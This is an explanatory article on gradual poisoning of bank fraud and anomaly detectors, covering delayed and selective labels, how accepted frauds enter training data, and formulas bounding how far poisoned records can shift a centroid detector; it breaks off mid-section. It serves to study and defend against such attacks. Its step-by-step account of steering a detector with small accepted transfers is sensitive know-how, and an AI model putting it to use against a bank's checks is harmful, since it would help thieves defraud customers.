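# Gradual poisoning of fraud and anomaly detectors

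## Detectors, decision boundaries and poisoned training data

Gradual poisoning is an attack on a fraud or anomaly detector through the data used to retrain it. A detector is a model that scores records, such as card payments or network connections, and flags those that appear fraudulent or abnormal. For example, a thief with access to a customer's online bank account wants to send €3,000 abroad. The bank's detector would block that transfer today, because the customer rarely sends more than €200. The thief therefore starts with a sum close to what the customer usually spends, and the detector passes it. The bank files the transfer as legitimate and later retrains the detector on a history that includes it. The thief then sends somewhat larger sums and, without anyone breaking into the bank's software, can get the €3,000 transfer past the detector after two months.

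Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), simulated attacks of this kind lasting up to a couple of months on data from an Italian bank. Each small transfer in such an attack is a poisoned record, a record that someone places in the training data to change what the model learns.

### Two families of detector

Most fraud detectors are supervised classifiers, which a bank trains on past payments labelled 1 for fraud or 0 for genuine. *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes the usual procedure. The model is a function h(x, θ) that takes a payment's features x and returns a class or a probability of fraud. Training searches for the parameters θ that bring the model's predictions closest to the labels. A single payment contains little information (an amount, a time, a merchant), so the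 bank adds features from the customer's history, such as average weekly spending or the place of the last purchase.

An anomaly detector models normal behaviour and flags whatever fits the model badly, so it needs no examples of fraud. One method groups customers with similar profiles and looks for payments that depart from the typical pattern. Another, the isolation forest, splits the data at random and treats a record as abnormal if a few splits separate it from the rest. Detectors for industrial plants often predict the next sensor readings and raise an alarm when the real readings stay too far from the prediction. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), called supervised methods by far the most popular for fraud, though a bank can set up an anomaly detector from unlabelled payments.

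Suppose a classifier and an anomaly detector both use two features of a payment: *a*, the amount divided by the customer's average, and *n*, the number of payments the customer has made that day. The classifier might flag a payment when *a* + 2*n* is more than 10. Its decision boundary, the set of points where the verdict changes from safe to suspicious, is then the straight line *a* + 2*n* = 10. The anomaly detector might take the average of past payments as its centre, say *a* = 1 and *n* = 2, and flag any payment more than 4 units away. Its decision boundary is then the circle (*a* − 1)² + (*n* − 2)² = 16.

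| Payment | *a* | *n* | Classifier (line) | Anomaly detector (circle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | passes | passes |
| One large purchase | 6 | 1 | passes | flags |
| Several fairly large purchases | 4 | 4 | flags | passes |
| Many very large purchases | 9 | 5 | flags | flags |

The two detectors disagree in the middle rows. The anomaly detector flags a single large purchase because it is unusual for this customer, but the classifier misses it because it doesn't resemble the frauds it learned from. The classifier flags a run of fairly large purchases because it does resemble those frauds, but the anomaly detector misses it because the run is close enough to the customer's average to fall inside the circle.

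Retraining redraws both boundaries. If many payments labelled genuine turn up near the line, it moves into the area where the classifier had previously seen mostly fraud. Accepted payments near one edge of the circle shift the average, and the whole circle moves with it. Real boundaries are much less tidy. A random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, has a boundary made of small steps, and the model may use hundreds of features. But the attacker still needs to move the boundary past one particular kind of payment.

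### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector usually returns a score, and the bank chooses the threshold t. In the notation of the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics*, the score p(x) is between 0 and 1, and the system classifies payment x as fraud if p(x) > t. A false positive is a genuine payment that the detector flags, and a false negative is a fraud that it misses. Recall is the share of all frauds that the detector catches, TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of frauds caught and FN the number missed. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraud, TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of false positives.

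Take 100,000 payments of which 1%, or 1,000, are fraud. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Detector | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 99.00% |
| High threshold | 700 | 300 | 990 | 70% | 41% | 98.71% |
| Low threshold | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 90% | 15% | 94.95% |

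The useless detector in the first row has the highest accuracy, which is the share of all verdicts that are right, so people who work on fraud look at recall and precision instead. Lowering the threshold catches 200 more frauds but raises 3,960 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a missed fraud costs and how many alarms the staff can check.

Real card data are harder still. Frauds made up about 0.2% of transactions in the two data sets of European online payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used. At that rate, a detector with the recall and false-alarm rate of the middle row would have a precision of only 12%. Staff time also affects where the boundary lies. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, so in their model the detector ranks the day's payments and sends the riskiest to the investigators. There is then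 no fixed threshold, and whether a payment raises an alert depends partly on the day's other payments.

### Why banks retrain

A detector becomes less accurate if nobody updates it, because legitimate and fraudulent behaviour both change over time. This ordinary change is called concept drift. Cardholders spend differently during the holidays. They also adopt new ways to pay, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives mobile wallets as an example. Fraudsters drop methods that have stopped working and try others.

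Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured the effect of delayed labels by comparing a classifier trained on the latest week of payments with one trained on about a week of payments that were already seven days old. The classifier with the fresher data had more precise top alerts and ranked payments better overall. No bank could run that classifier, because it needs correct labels for every payment immediately, but the comparison shows that a week's delay matters.

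In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained an isolation forest, a type of anomaly detector, on the earliest 60% of a public card-fraud data set and tested it without retraining on four later periods. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 in the first of these periods to 0.20 in the last. Retrained versions scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher but also declined. Those gains probably overstate the benefit of retraining, because Ozechi also tested models on periods earlier than the one that supplied their training data, whereas a bank can only use a model on transactions that come after its training data. Some of the decline may come from the falling share of fraud in the data, which lowers precision even if the detector is as good as before.

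Ozechi uses "concept drift" more narrowly, to mean a change in how likely a payment with given features is to be fraud. Ozechi calls a change in the kinds of payments people make "data drift", and found only data drift in this data set. Banks have to retrain for either kind of drift, and the broad sense of "concept drift" covers both.

Some teams retrain every night, others when an alarm goes off or somebody notices a problem, and according to *When to Retrain* (2026), production systems commonly default to a fixed schedule. Each time, the bank refits the detector on a retraining window, a span of past data that typically moves forward with the calendar. The bank, not the attacker, assigns the labels in that window, mostly by counting a payment as genuine if nobody has disputed it after a certain time. The thief in the opening example can exploit that rule, and if the bank stopped retraining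 to prevent this, the detector would become outdated. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) lists retraining as a separate point of attack.

### Poisoning, evasion and sabotage

Poisoning changes a model, while evasion gets a record past the model without changing it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places poisoning at the training stage and evasion once the model is in use. Older papers call poisoning attacks "causative" and evasion attacks "exploratory".

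In a gradual attack on a bank, a single payment can both evade the detector and poison it. Paladini and colleagues point out that a fraudulent transfer that the detector passes is a successful evasion, and becomes a poisoned record when the bank adds it to the training set. The evasion has to come first, which makes the attack gradual. Much research on poisoning lets the attacker insert whatever records would do most damage, but a thief who has to get records past the detector can only use those that already lie on the safe side of the decision boundary. In the example with the circle, every poisoned payment must fall inside the current circle, which limits how far one round of retraining can move the centre. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes the same limit for a plant whose operator periodically retrains the detector on new sensor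 data, where the poisoned readings must also go undetected.

Attackers also differ in their goals. General sabotage, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse on everything. In an early example, the attacker sends spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail. The spam filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block ordinary messages, so the user switches it off. Targeted poisoning changes the model's classification of chosen cases and leaves its overall accuracy almost unchanged.

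A thief has good reason to prefer targeted poisoning, because a bank that notices its detector failing will repair or replace it. According to NIST, sabotage can usually be detected from standard performance figures, but targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. The table of invented detectors suggests why, since letting through 20 of the 700 frauds caught at the high threshold would lower recall only from 70% to 68% and accuracy from 98.71% to 98.69%.

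The categories can overlap. NIST lists poisoning of industrial detectors under availability, but describes its aim as keeping real attacks undetected. According to the 2020 paper on industrial control systems, its poisoning lets specific attacks through without substantially affecting normal operations, which makes it targeted poisoning by the definition above.

### Two ways for a poisoned record to look clean

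The thief's small transfers carry the wrong label, "genuine", in the bank's database, and nothing about them stands out. If an investigator telephoned the customer, the customer would deny making the payment, and the investigator would change the label to "fraud". Each transfer is an accepted fraud, meaning a fraudulent record that the detector passed and the bank stores as legitimate.

Clean-label poisoning uses correctly labelled records. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) describes samples that still appear correctly labelled when human experts examine them carefully, but contain small changes that push the decision boundary to the wrong place. In the typical experiment, the attacker alters a photograph so slightly that anyone would still give it the same label, but the model's internal representation of it now resembles that of a photograph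 from another class. The equivalent at a bank would be a purchase that the attacker makes with their own card and money, and chooses for its effect on the next version of the detector.

Better investigation can expose a fraud that was accepted as legitimate, and once the bank corrects the label, the detector can train on an accurate record. In clean-label poisoning the label is already correct, so an investigator who calls the cardholder will hear a truthful confirmation of the purchase and find nothing to correct.

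The literature does not always distinguish clean-label attacks from those that produce false labels. NIST calls an attack "clean-label" if the attacker does not control the labels, even if an expert would consider them wrong. Accepted fraud can meet that definition because the bank assigns the label. The distinction is even less clear for anomaly detectors, whose training data may contain no labels. If the operator includes an accepted fraud among the examples of normal behaviour, that record is wrong in the same way as one with a false label.

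Gradual attacks on fraud systems mostly rely on fraud that the system accepts, so the attacker makes money at every step. Much of the research on images studies clean-label poisoning instead. All but one of the targeted clean-label methods that NIST reviews have been tested only on image data, and the exception requires control of a large fraction of the training set. Success rates from those experiments are weak evidence about banks, because someone who poisons an image data set can adjust every pixel, while a thief has less control over the data. In the attack that Paladini and colleagues model, the thief chooses the amount and time of a transfer, and the bank's own system calculates the aggregated features from the customer's history.

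## How accepted fraud becomes a training example

Bank staff check very few payments, so most labels in a bank's training data are unconfirmed assumptions. Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to make a €90 purchase. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe the route such a payment takes, based on the system of a payment company they worked with.

### From payment to label

The terminal first checks things like the PIN, the balance and the spending limit. Blocking rules then refuse payments that are plainly fraudulent. These rules must be fast and rarely stop an honest customer, so the €90 purchase goes through. The detector scores the payment only after this, once the system has added features from the cardholder's history. If the score is among the day's highest, an investigator phones the cardholder and records the answer as the label, "genuine" or "fraudulent". After confirming a fraud,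 the investigator usually checks the card's other recent payments, so one alert can expose earlier frauds that the detector missed.

The €90 purchase raises no alert, and no investigator looks at it. The cardholder may still notice and dispute it, which can lead to a chargeback that returns the money. If nobody disputes the purchase in time, it enters the training data labeled "genuine" by default.

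Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed a wait of seven days in most of their experiments and 15 days in others, and they mention a month as an example from practice. With a seven-day wait and daily retraining, the purchase might have this history:

| Day | Event | Stored label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The detector passes the purchase | none |
| 7 | No dispute has arrived, and the bank retrains on the purchase | genuine |
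| 25 | The cardholder reads a statement and disputes the purchase | fraud |
| 25, evening | The bank retrains with the corrected label | fraud |

The detector learns from a wrong label for 18 days. The correction may take longer to take effect, because banks test and validate a new model before they use it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) treats this delay as separate from the delay in labels. Correcting this label also does nothing about other frauds that the detector passed during those 18 days. If the cardholder never notices the purchase, the label stays wrong until the record is too old for the retraining window.

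### Why the bank learns the truth mainly about alerts

*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) used 12 million card payments from the payment company Worldline, about 200,000 a day. Investigators could check 100 cards a day, which labeled roughly 0.2% of the data. They checked the cards most likely to be fraudulent. In one 15-day sample, only 0.13% of all cards were fraudulent, but the share was 23% among cards with scores above 0.95 and 62% among those above 0.99.

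Fraud is so rare among unchecked payments that the label "genuine" is nearly always right. Carcillo and colleagues found that adding 1,000 random unchecked payments a day to the training data, all labelled genuine, raised the precision of the top 100 alerts by 5.84% compared with training on the investigators' labels alone. At the data's fraud rate of about 0.2%, about two of those 1,000 payments would be frauds. A bank therefore has a good reason to label unchecked payments genuine by default, even though the label is wrong for every fraud that both the detector and the customer miss.

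Statisticians call this problem selective labelling. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the observed label as

Y = Z · Y*

where Y* is the true label and Z shows whether anybody observed it. At a bank, Y* would be 1 for fraud and 0 for a genuine payment, and Z would be 1 if an investigator or the customer checked the payment. An unchecked fraud has Y* = 1 and Z = 0, so Y = 0, the same value that a genuine payment gets.

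Delay alone would do less harm. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), performance figures are only out of date if neither the model nor the true label affects which labels arrive. They become biased when the model's decisions determine which labels people see, as when staff review only alerts. Insurers have the same problem because they learn about fraud only from the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that a model updated on such claims may not learn properly, because looking for familiar fraud leaves less effort for finding new kinds.

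One remedy is to treat records labeled "genuine" as unverified. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) does this and estimates η, the probability that a fraud goes unconfirmed. The method assumes η is the same for every record. A thief who imitates the customer's own payments breaks that assumption. If η is 0.1 for fraud in general but close to 1 for this thief's payments, a correction based on the average will be far too small for those payments.

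Fraud labels can be missing for many accounts. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a detection method that flagged 385 users of an online platform who had no fraud label. The researchers picked 20 of them at random and looked them up about 15 months later. The platform had deactivated all 20 accounts, and the case notes pointed to payment fraud. The sample is small, though. Even if a tenth of the 385 users were honest, a random sample of 20 would include no honest users about one time in eight.

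### How long correction takes

Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the time between the first fraud on a card and the blocking of the card in a real system. The company blocked 1% of the fraudulent cards within an hour, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days, which is why many researchers assume a delay of about that length. The measurement can't include frauds that nobody discovered, and Nguyen and colleagues note that cardholders sometimes report a fraud weeks after the payment.

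Alashwali, Mysuru Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud*, surveyed 150 victims in the United States. Half discovered the fraud by finding a payment they hadn't made on a statement, and 35% through an alert from their bank or card issuer. Of the 150, 86% reported the fraud, and nearly all the others said the bank had already found it. Victims sometimes noticed small losses, as 40 of them had lost $50 or less, but two people didn't report the fraud because the loss seemed too small to matter. The survey included only people who knew they had been defrauded, so it can't show how many victims never find out.

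A bank could wait longer before trusting the default label, but its detector would then learn from older data. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), a study of fraud control in online shopping, describes the same choice between outdated labels and labels that are not yet final and may mislead.

All these figures are for cards, and there seem to be no comparable published figures for bank transfers. Paladini and colleagues assume in their simulation that a victim is protected only if the detector flags one of the fraudulent transfers, because bank staff usually review only flagged transfers. This assumption ignores customers who read their statements. If transfer customers are like the card victims in the survey, many real attacks would end sooner than the simulated ones.

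### Two channels of influence

An accepted fraud can affect later verdicts by entering the training set and changing the detector at the next refit. It can also enter the customer's history, where it immediately changes the features of that customer's next payment without changing the detector.

The detectors that Paladini and colleagues tested use features such as the number, sum and average of a customer's transfers over periods from an hour to 30 days. When the bank calculates these features, it leaves out known frauds because they are not part of the customer's behaviour. It includes any fraud that the detector accepted, because it doesn't know that the transfer was fraudulent.

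Suppose a customer has made ten transfers averaging €100 in the past 30 days, and a thief then sends €210 to an account the customer has never paid. The table shows how a later €550 transfer to the same account would look to the detector with and without the €210 transfer in the history, if nothing else changes.

| Feature of the €550 transfer | Without the €210 transfer | With it |
|---|---|---|
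| Average of the past 30 days | €100 | €110 |
| Amount divided by that average | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Number of transfers in the past 30 days | 10 | 11 |
| New payee | yes | no |

The €550 transfer now looks less unusual, and it no longer goes to a new payee. Four of the six detectors in the simulation use "new payee" as a feature, and all six count earlier transfers to the same payee. The change doesn't always help the thief, since many transfers in a short time are suspicious in themselves. The effect also fades once the €210 transfer drops out of the 30-day average.

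Nguyen and colleagues found that more than 90% of the accounts had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% had at least three. By then the company had blocked only 30% of the cards. On many of the remaining cards, the system was already comparing new payments with a history that included the fraud.

Fraud in the training set can affect more customers, because a bank that uses one model for everybody applies what it learned from one customer's records to all the others. But each record has less influence. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, doubt that even many fraudsters working together could add enough payments to affect the training of a large system. At 200,000 payments a day, 100 accepted frauds in an eight-day retraining window make up 0.006% of the data (ν = 0.00006). Lunghi and colleagues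 add that retraining can give recent data disproportionate influence, which would make poisoning easier.

The poisoning share also depends on how the bank builds its models. *AdvBench*, Biarese's thesis on attacks against bank fraud detectors, distinguishes systems that use a single model from those that use one per customer. If a customer has made 40 payments and a thief adds ten that the detector passes, the thief controls a fifth of that customer's training data (ν = 0.2). This makes the customer's model far more exposed than one trained on the whole bank's records.

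Both channels operate in the simulation by Paladini and colleagues, so the amount stolen does not measure the effect of retraining alone.

### What the attacker cannot choose

The bank assigns the labels, so a thief can influence them only by submitting payments that the system is likely to pass and the customer is likely to overlook. Lunghi and colleagues point out that even after a payment passes, the thief can't be sure the fraud will go undetected, because an investigator may still examine the payment and block the card later.

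The thief has little control over the features either. The thief can choose the number, amounts and times of the transfers, but most features also depend on the customer's real payments. The features also constrain one another. For example, a thief can't lower the 30-day average without changing the 30-day sum or count, because the average is the sum divided by the count.

Many attacks from image research start by working out which feature values would deceive the model. Against a bank, the attacker would also need a series of real payments that produces those values. Lunghi and colleagues call such a series extremely hard or even impossible to find. The attacker also cannot see some features, such as the recent number of frauds at a payment terminal.

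### Detectors that learn without labels

An anomaly detector needs no labels, so its operator can retrain it without waiting for disputes. If the operator refits it every night on the records it accepted that day, an accepted fraud can affect the model within hours. When a customer complains, there is no label to correct, so the operator has to find the record and remove it from the training data. Otherwise, the detector will keep treating it as an example of normal behaviour.

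Removing the record from an anomaly detector's training data also achieves less than relabelling it would in a classifier. The corrected label gives a classifier an example of fraud at that point, which pushes the decision boundary back towards legitimate behaviour. Removal gives no such example to a detector that models only normal behaviour, and only reduces its training data by one record.

Training a detector without labels avoids the default label but makes the detector less accurate. Carcillo and colleagues tested six unsupervised methods on their card data, including an isolation forest, and all six were much less accurate at finding fraud than detectors trained with investigators' labels.

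### When the error gets corrected

The bank has the best chance of stopping a gradual attack if the victim loses money, notices quickly and reports it. United States rules encourage quick reporting by limiting a customer's liability to $50 if they report an unauthorised transfer within two business days, according to Alashwali and colleagues. An investigator can correct several wrong labels after one report by checking the card's other recent payments. Staff can also check a random sample of the payments the detector passed, which doesn't require a complaint but leaves less time to investigate likely frauds.

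Some crimes have no victim at the bank who would complain. The holder of a mule account, for example, receives stolen money and passes it on. The holder usually has no reason to dispute these payments, and the person who lost the money may be a customer of another bank. Unless that bank forwards the complaint, the mule's bank may keep the payments on record as legitimate.

Money laundering in general has the same gap, since the sender and the receiver may both want the payment to go through. *AMLgentex* (2025), a paper on data for laundering research, describes labeling errors in both directions. Investigators may report a harmless transaction out of caution, and a report to the authorities does not confirm that anyone laundered money. They may also close a real case by mistake, or the monitoring system may miss it. With no customer to dispute a missed transaction, its "legitimate" label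 can last as long as the bank keeps the record in its training data.

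## How far a model of normal behaviour can be dragged

A poisoned record can change an anomaly detector only if the current model accepts it. Researchers have calculated how much protection this gives the simplest such detector, which consists of a centre and a fixed radius.

The problem came out of work on email viruses. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes a detector that a group at Berkeley built to catch infected outgoing mail. The group never considered that its training data might contain malicious messages. Nelson studied that danger using a simpler detector, which was easier to analyse. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the first analysis to a 2005 thesis by Nelson and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph. That analysis covers a detector that keeps every record. *Security Analysis of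 Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) extended it to detectors that discard records and to attackers who control only part of the data.

### The detector and the attacker

The circle in the first section was a detector of this type. Its centre *c*, the average of *n* training records, lay at (1, 2), and its radius *r* was 4. The detector scores each new record when it arrives. If the record lies inside the circle, the detector adds it to the training data, which moves the centre a little. Otherwise, the detector raises an alarm and leaves the model unchanged.

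The radius never changes. Kloft and Laskov think this is reasonable, because operators usually set the threshold by hand after looking at the alarms. If the detector learned the radius from its data, the attacker could poison the radius too.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a target record *A* that lies outside the circle. They can add records but can't alter or delete existing ones. The analysis assumes they also know the algorithm, the training data and where the centre is at every moment. That is plausible on a computer network, where someone who listens to the same traffic can estimate the centre. A thief who attacks a bank knows much less, so for banks the results describe a worst case.

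### Why the best poisoned record lies on the edge

Let *u* be the direction from the centre to the target, as a vector of length 1. If the detector holds *n* records and accepts a new record *x*, the new centre is

c′ = c + (x − c) / (n + 1)

The centre therefore moves straight towards the new record, by 1/(n + 1) of the distance between them. Only movement in the direction *u* helps the attacker, and that part is (x − c)·u / (n + 1). Since the detector accepts nothing further away than *r*, it can't be more than r / (n + 1). A single point achieves this maximum:

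x = c + r·u

The most effective poisoned record lies where the line from the centre to the target crosses the edge of the circle. A record further along the line would move the centre more, but the detector would reject it. A record elsewhere on the edge would move the centre partly sideways. The edge moves with the centre, so the next poisoned record can lie slightly closer to the target.

Suppose the target is the single large purchase from the first section, which was six times the customer's average and the customer's only payment that day. The poisoned record that would move the centre furthest towards the target is 4.92 times the average and payment number 1.22 of the day, which is impossible because a payment number must be whole. But a first payment of 4.87 times the average lies just inside the circle and moves the centre 99.8% as far. This calculation treats the customer's average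 as constant, although accepted payments would change it. With thousands of features that depend on one another, being limited to possible payments can reduce the movement much more.

### Measuring the movement in radii

After *i* poisoned records, the displacement is

D = (cᵢ − c₀)·u / r

where c₀ is the original centre and cᵢ the current one. D is the distance that the centre has moved towards the target, measured in radii. The detector accepts the target as soon as the edge reaches it, so the attacker has to cover the distance from the target to the edge, not to the centre. The single large purchase lies 5.10 units from the centre of a circle with radius 4, and needs D = (5.10 − 4) / 4 = 0.275. The "many very large purchases" in the same table lie 8.54 units away and need D = 1.14.

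Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) point out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that a detector with a small radius, fitted tightly around the normal data, is harder to poison. Each poisoned record then moves the centre a shorter distance. But a tighter circle also excludes more legitimate records, which causes more false alarms.

### A detector that keeps every record

Assume for now that every record arriving during the attack is poisoned. If the detector keeps all its data, the first poisoned record moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) radii, the second by 1/(n + 2), and so on:

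D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)

Each term is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x over the unit interval just before it. The whole sum is therefore smaller than the area from n to n + i, which gives

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for *i* gives the number of poisoned records that the attacker needs:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

The minimum size of the training set, including poisoned records, grows exponentially with the distance the attacker moves the centre. Each further radius multiplies it by e, or about 2.7. This is largely because the attacker's own earlier records stay in the average and make the centre harder to move.

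The formula lets the centre move after every record, but many operators retrain in batches. All the poisoned records between two refits must then fit inside the same circle. The new centre is an average of the old centre and points no further away than the edge, so one refit can never move it a full radius, however many records the attacker sends. Nelson worked out the best way to spread the records over T refits, which needs at least

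i ≥ n((1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1)

With n = 1,000, moving the centre by one radius takes 3,000 poisoned records over two refits and 1,868 over ten. An attacker who can wait for more refits therefore needs fewer records, with the total approaching 1,718 as the number of refits grows.

### A detector that forgets

Most operators don't keep all their data, because the detector would adapt ever more slowly. Kloft and Laskov analysed detectors that hold the number of records at *n* and remove something whenever a new record comes in. In the simplest version, the detector removes one record's worth of weight from the current centre:

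c′ = c + (x − c) / n

Now each poisoned record on the edge moves the centre by 1/n radii, however many came before, and so

D = i/n

If the detector instead drops a record at random, the same formula holds on average. The table compares a detector that keeps every record with one that stays at 1,000 records. Each figure is the smallest whole number of poisoned records that the formulas allow.

| Displacement needed | Keeps all data (n = 1,000 at the start) | Fixed at 1,000 records |
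|---|---|---|
| 0.275 radii (the single large purchase) | 317 | 275 |
| 1 radius | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

A bank's retraining window usually drops the oldest records. Kloft and Laskov say only that this case works similarly, but a calculation suggests that it is easier to attack. Until poisoned records fill the window, the records that drop out are legitimate and lie, on average, at the original centre. Each replacement therefore moves the centre by (1 + D)/n radii instead of 1/n. On that basis, with n = 1,000, about 694 poisoned records would move the centre by one radius.

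A detector that drops whichever record is most similar to the new one keeps its remaining data varied, but an attacker can still move its centre. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack on such a detector with 100 training records and between 2 and 100 features. The centre moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster with more features. With few features, the detector was about as hard to move as one that keeps every record. With many, it was easier to move than the simplest version, because records lie far apart in a space with many dimensions, so a poisoned record can be a long way from the legitimate one it replaces.

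Forgetting old records makes the detector easier to move because each new record has more weight, but that weight also lets the detector follow honest changes. If customers change their habits permanently, a detector that keeps only the latest 1,000 records will contain only the new habits after 1,000 payments. A detector that has kept 100,000 old records will by then have moved about 1% of the way. Nelson accepts that this loss of adaptability makes a detector that never forgets considerably less useful.

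A longer window is a compromise. With 10,000 records instead of 1,000, the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned records, but the detector also needs ten times as many payments to adapt. The benefit of keeping all data depends on where the attacker's target lies. In the table, keeping all data means that a shift of three radii takes more than six times as many poisoned records, but getting the single large purchase accepted takes only 15% more.

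### An attacker who controls only part of the data

In practice, other customers keep making payments during an attack. Kloft and Laskov therefore let each arriving record be poisoned with probability ν and legitimate otherwise. They assume that legitimate records lie at the original centre on average. For the simplest version of the forgetting detector, a poisoned record pushes the centre 1/n radii towards the target. A legitimate record pulls it back by D/n on average, because it lies D radii behind the current centre. The expected displacement after the next record is then

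E(Dᵢ₊₁) = E(Dᵢ) + ν/n − (1 − ν)E(Dᵢ)/n

The push stays the same throughout the attack, while the pull gets stronger as the centre moves away. They balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

A window that drops the oldest records has the same balance point. At that point, a share ν of its records lies D + 1 radii from the original centre and the rest lie at the centre on average, which gives the same equation, D = ν(D + 1).

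This limit doesn't depend on time or on the length of the window. An attacker who controls 5% of the data gets about 61% of the way to the limit after one window's worth of records and 94% after three, so continuing for another year would gain them almost nothing.

| Poisoning share ν | Limit on expected displacement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006% | 0.00006 radii | 100 accepted frauds in eight days of a large payment company's data |
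| 5% | 0.053 radii | |
| 20% | 0.25 radii | ten poisoned payments among a customer's fifty |
| 50% | 1 radius | |
| 75% | 3 radii | |

The examples are the bank-wide and single-customer models from the previous section. Solved for ν, the formula gives the share that a particular target requires:

ν ≥ D / (1 + D)

For the single large purchase this is 21.6%, so the thief with ten payments out of fifty would, on average, just fail.

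The limit holds only on average, because the centre also moves at random as individual records arrive. For n = 1,000 and ν = 5%, the standard deviation can reach about 0.024 radii by Kloft and Laskov's variance formula, nearly half the limit. The attacker needs the detector to accept the target only once, so a random move in the right direction may be enough. With 100,000 records, that maximum falls to about 0.0024 radii. In a simulation of that size with ν = 5%, the centre followed the predicted curve closely over 500,000 arriving records. The limit is therefore most reliable for detectors with a lot of data, and gives weaker protection to a model of one customer.

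An attack fails when the displacement it needs is larger than ν/(1 − ν). The 2012 paper has a misprint in the inequality after the result, which implies that an attack fails if the target is closer than the limit.

The assumption that legitimate records stay centred on the same point also excludes concept drift. If customers' ordinary behaviour shifts towards the attacker's target, legitimate records will move the centre towards it too, instead of pulling it back. Assuming only that each record is poisoned with a fixed probability is less restrictive. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) applies this assumption to other models that learn as data arrive, and derives guarantees that hold even if the attacker watches the model and adapts each record to its current state.

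### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

The limit of ν/(1 − ν) also depends on the detector accepting every legitimate record even after its centre has moved. Some legitimate records on the far side would actually fall outside the circle, so the detector would reject them and they would no longer pull the centre back. If an attacker supplies 5% of all records and the detector rejects half of the legitimate ones, the attacker's share of the accepted records rises to 9.5%. The centre then moves faster and excludes still more legitimate records.

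Kloft and Laskov therefore added a cap, α, on the share of legitimate records that the detector may reject. If the rate goes above α, the operator treats the detector as under attack and restores an earlier, safe centre. With this cap, the expected displacement is at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

When α = 0, this equals the earlier limit. For ν = 5%, the limit rises from 0.053 radii to 0.058 with a cap of 0.5% and to 0.063 with a cap of 1%, so a low cap keeps it close to its ideal value. The proof assumes that legitimate records are spread symmetrically around the original centre along the direction of the attack. If they are not, restoring the safe centre might itself move the detector towards the target.

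The result suggests that operators should monitor the false-alarm rate and stop updating the detector when it gets too high. To estimate the rate reliably, they can store new records for a period such as 24 hours and add them to the training data only if the rate is still acceptable. In Kloft and Laskov's tests, the detector started with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and they judged a cap of 0.5% high enough to avoid disrupting normal operation. They measured the rate on only 500 held-out records, though, so each false alarm changed it by 0.2 percentage points, and one or two records could separate a safe reading from an unsafe one.

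The rule would suit a bank in that investigators check alerts, so the bank knows more about its false alarms than about the frauds it misses. But concept drift also raises the rate of false alarms, so the rule could freeze the detector just when it most needed new data. The rule also offers little protection when the attacker's target is close to the edge, because the attacker may need to move the centre only slightly, leaving hardly any legitimate records outside.

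### A test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on a random sample of 2,950 ordinary requests, drawn from ten days of traffic to the web server of Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. Their targets were 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit that security staff use to test their own systems. An exploit is an input that makes a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

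In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all the incoming data. The detector had 250 training records and dropped whichever one was most similar to each new arrival. Depending on the exploit, the attacker had to make replacements equal to 2% to 35% of the original number of records before the detector accepted the exploit. The centre moved about half as fast as D = i/n predicts, probably mainly because the attacker had to build real requests, which only approximated the ideal poisoned records.

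In a second experiment, Kloft and Laskov considered attackers who control a limited share of the traffic. They calculated a centre from 1,000 ordinary requests and set the radius so that about 0.1% of such requests fell outside. The 20 exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond the edge. By the formula ν = D/(1 + D), where D is that distance, an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to move the centre far enough.

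They then simulated the attack for the nearest and the farthest exploit:

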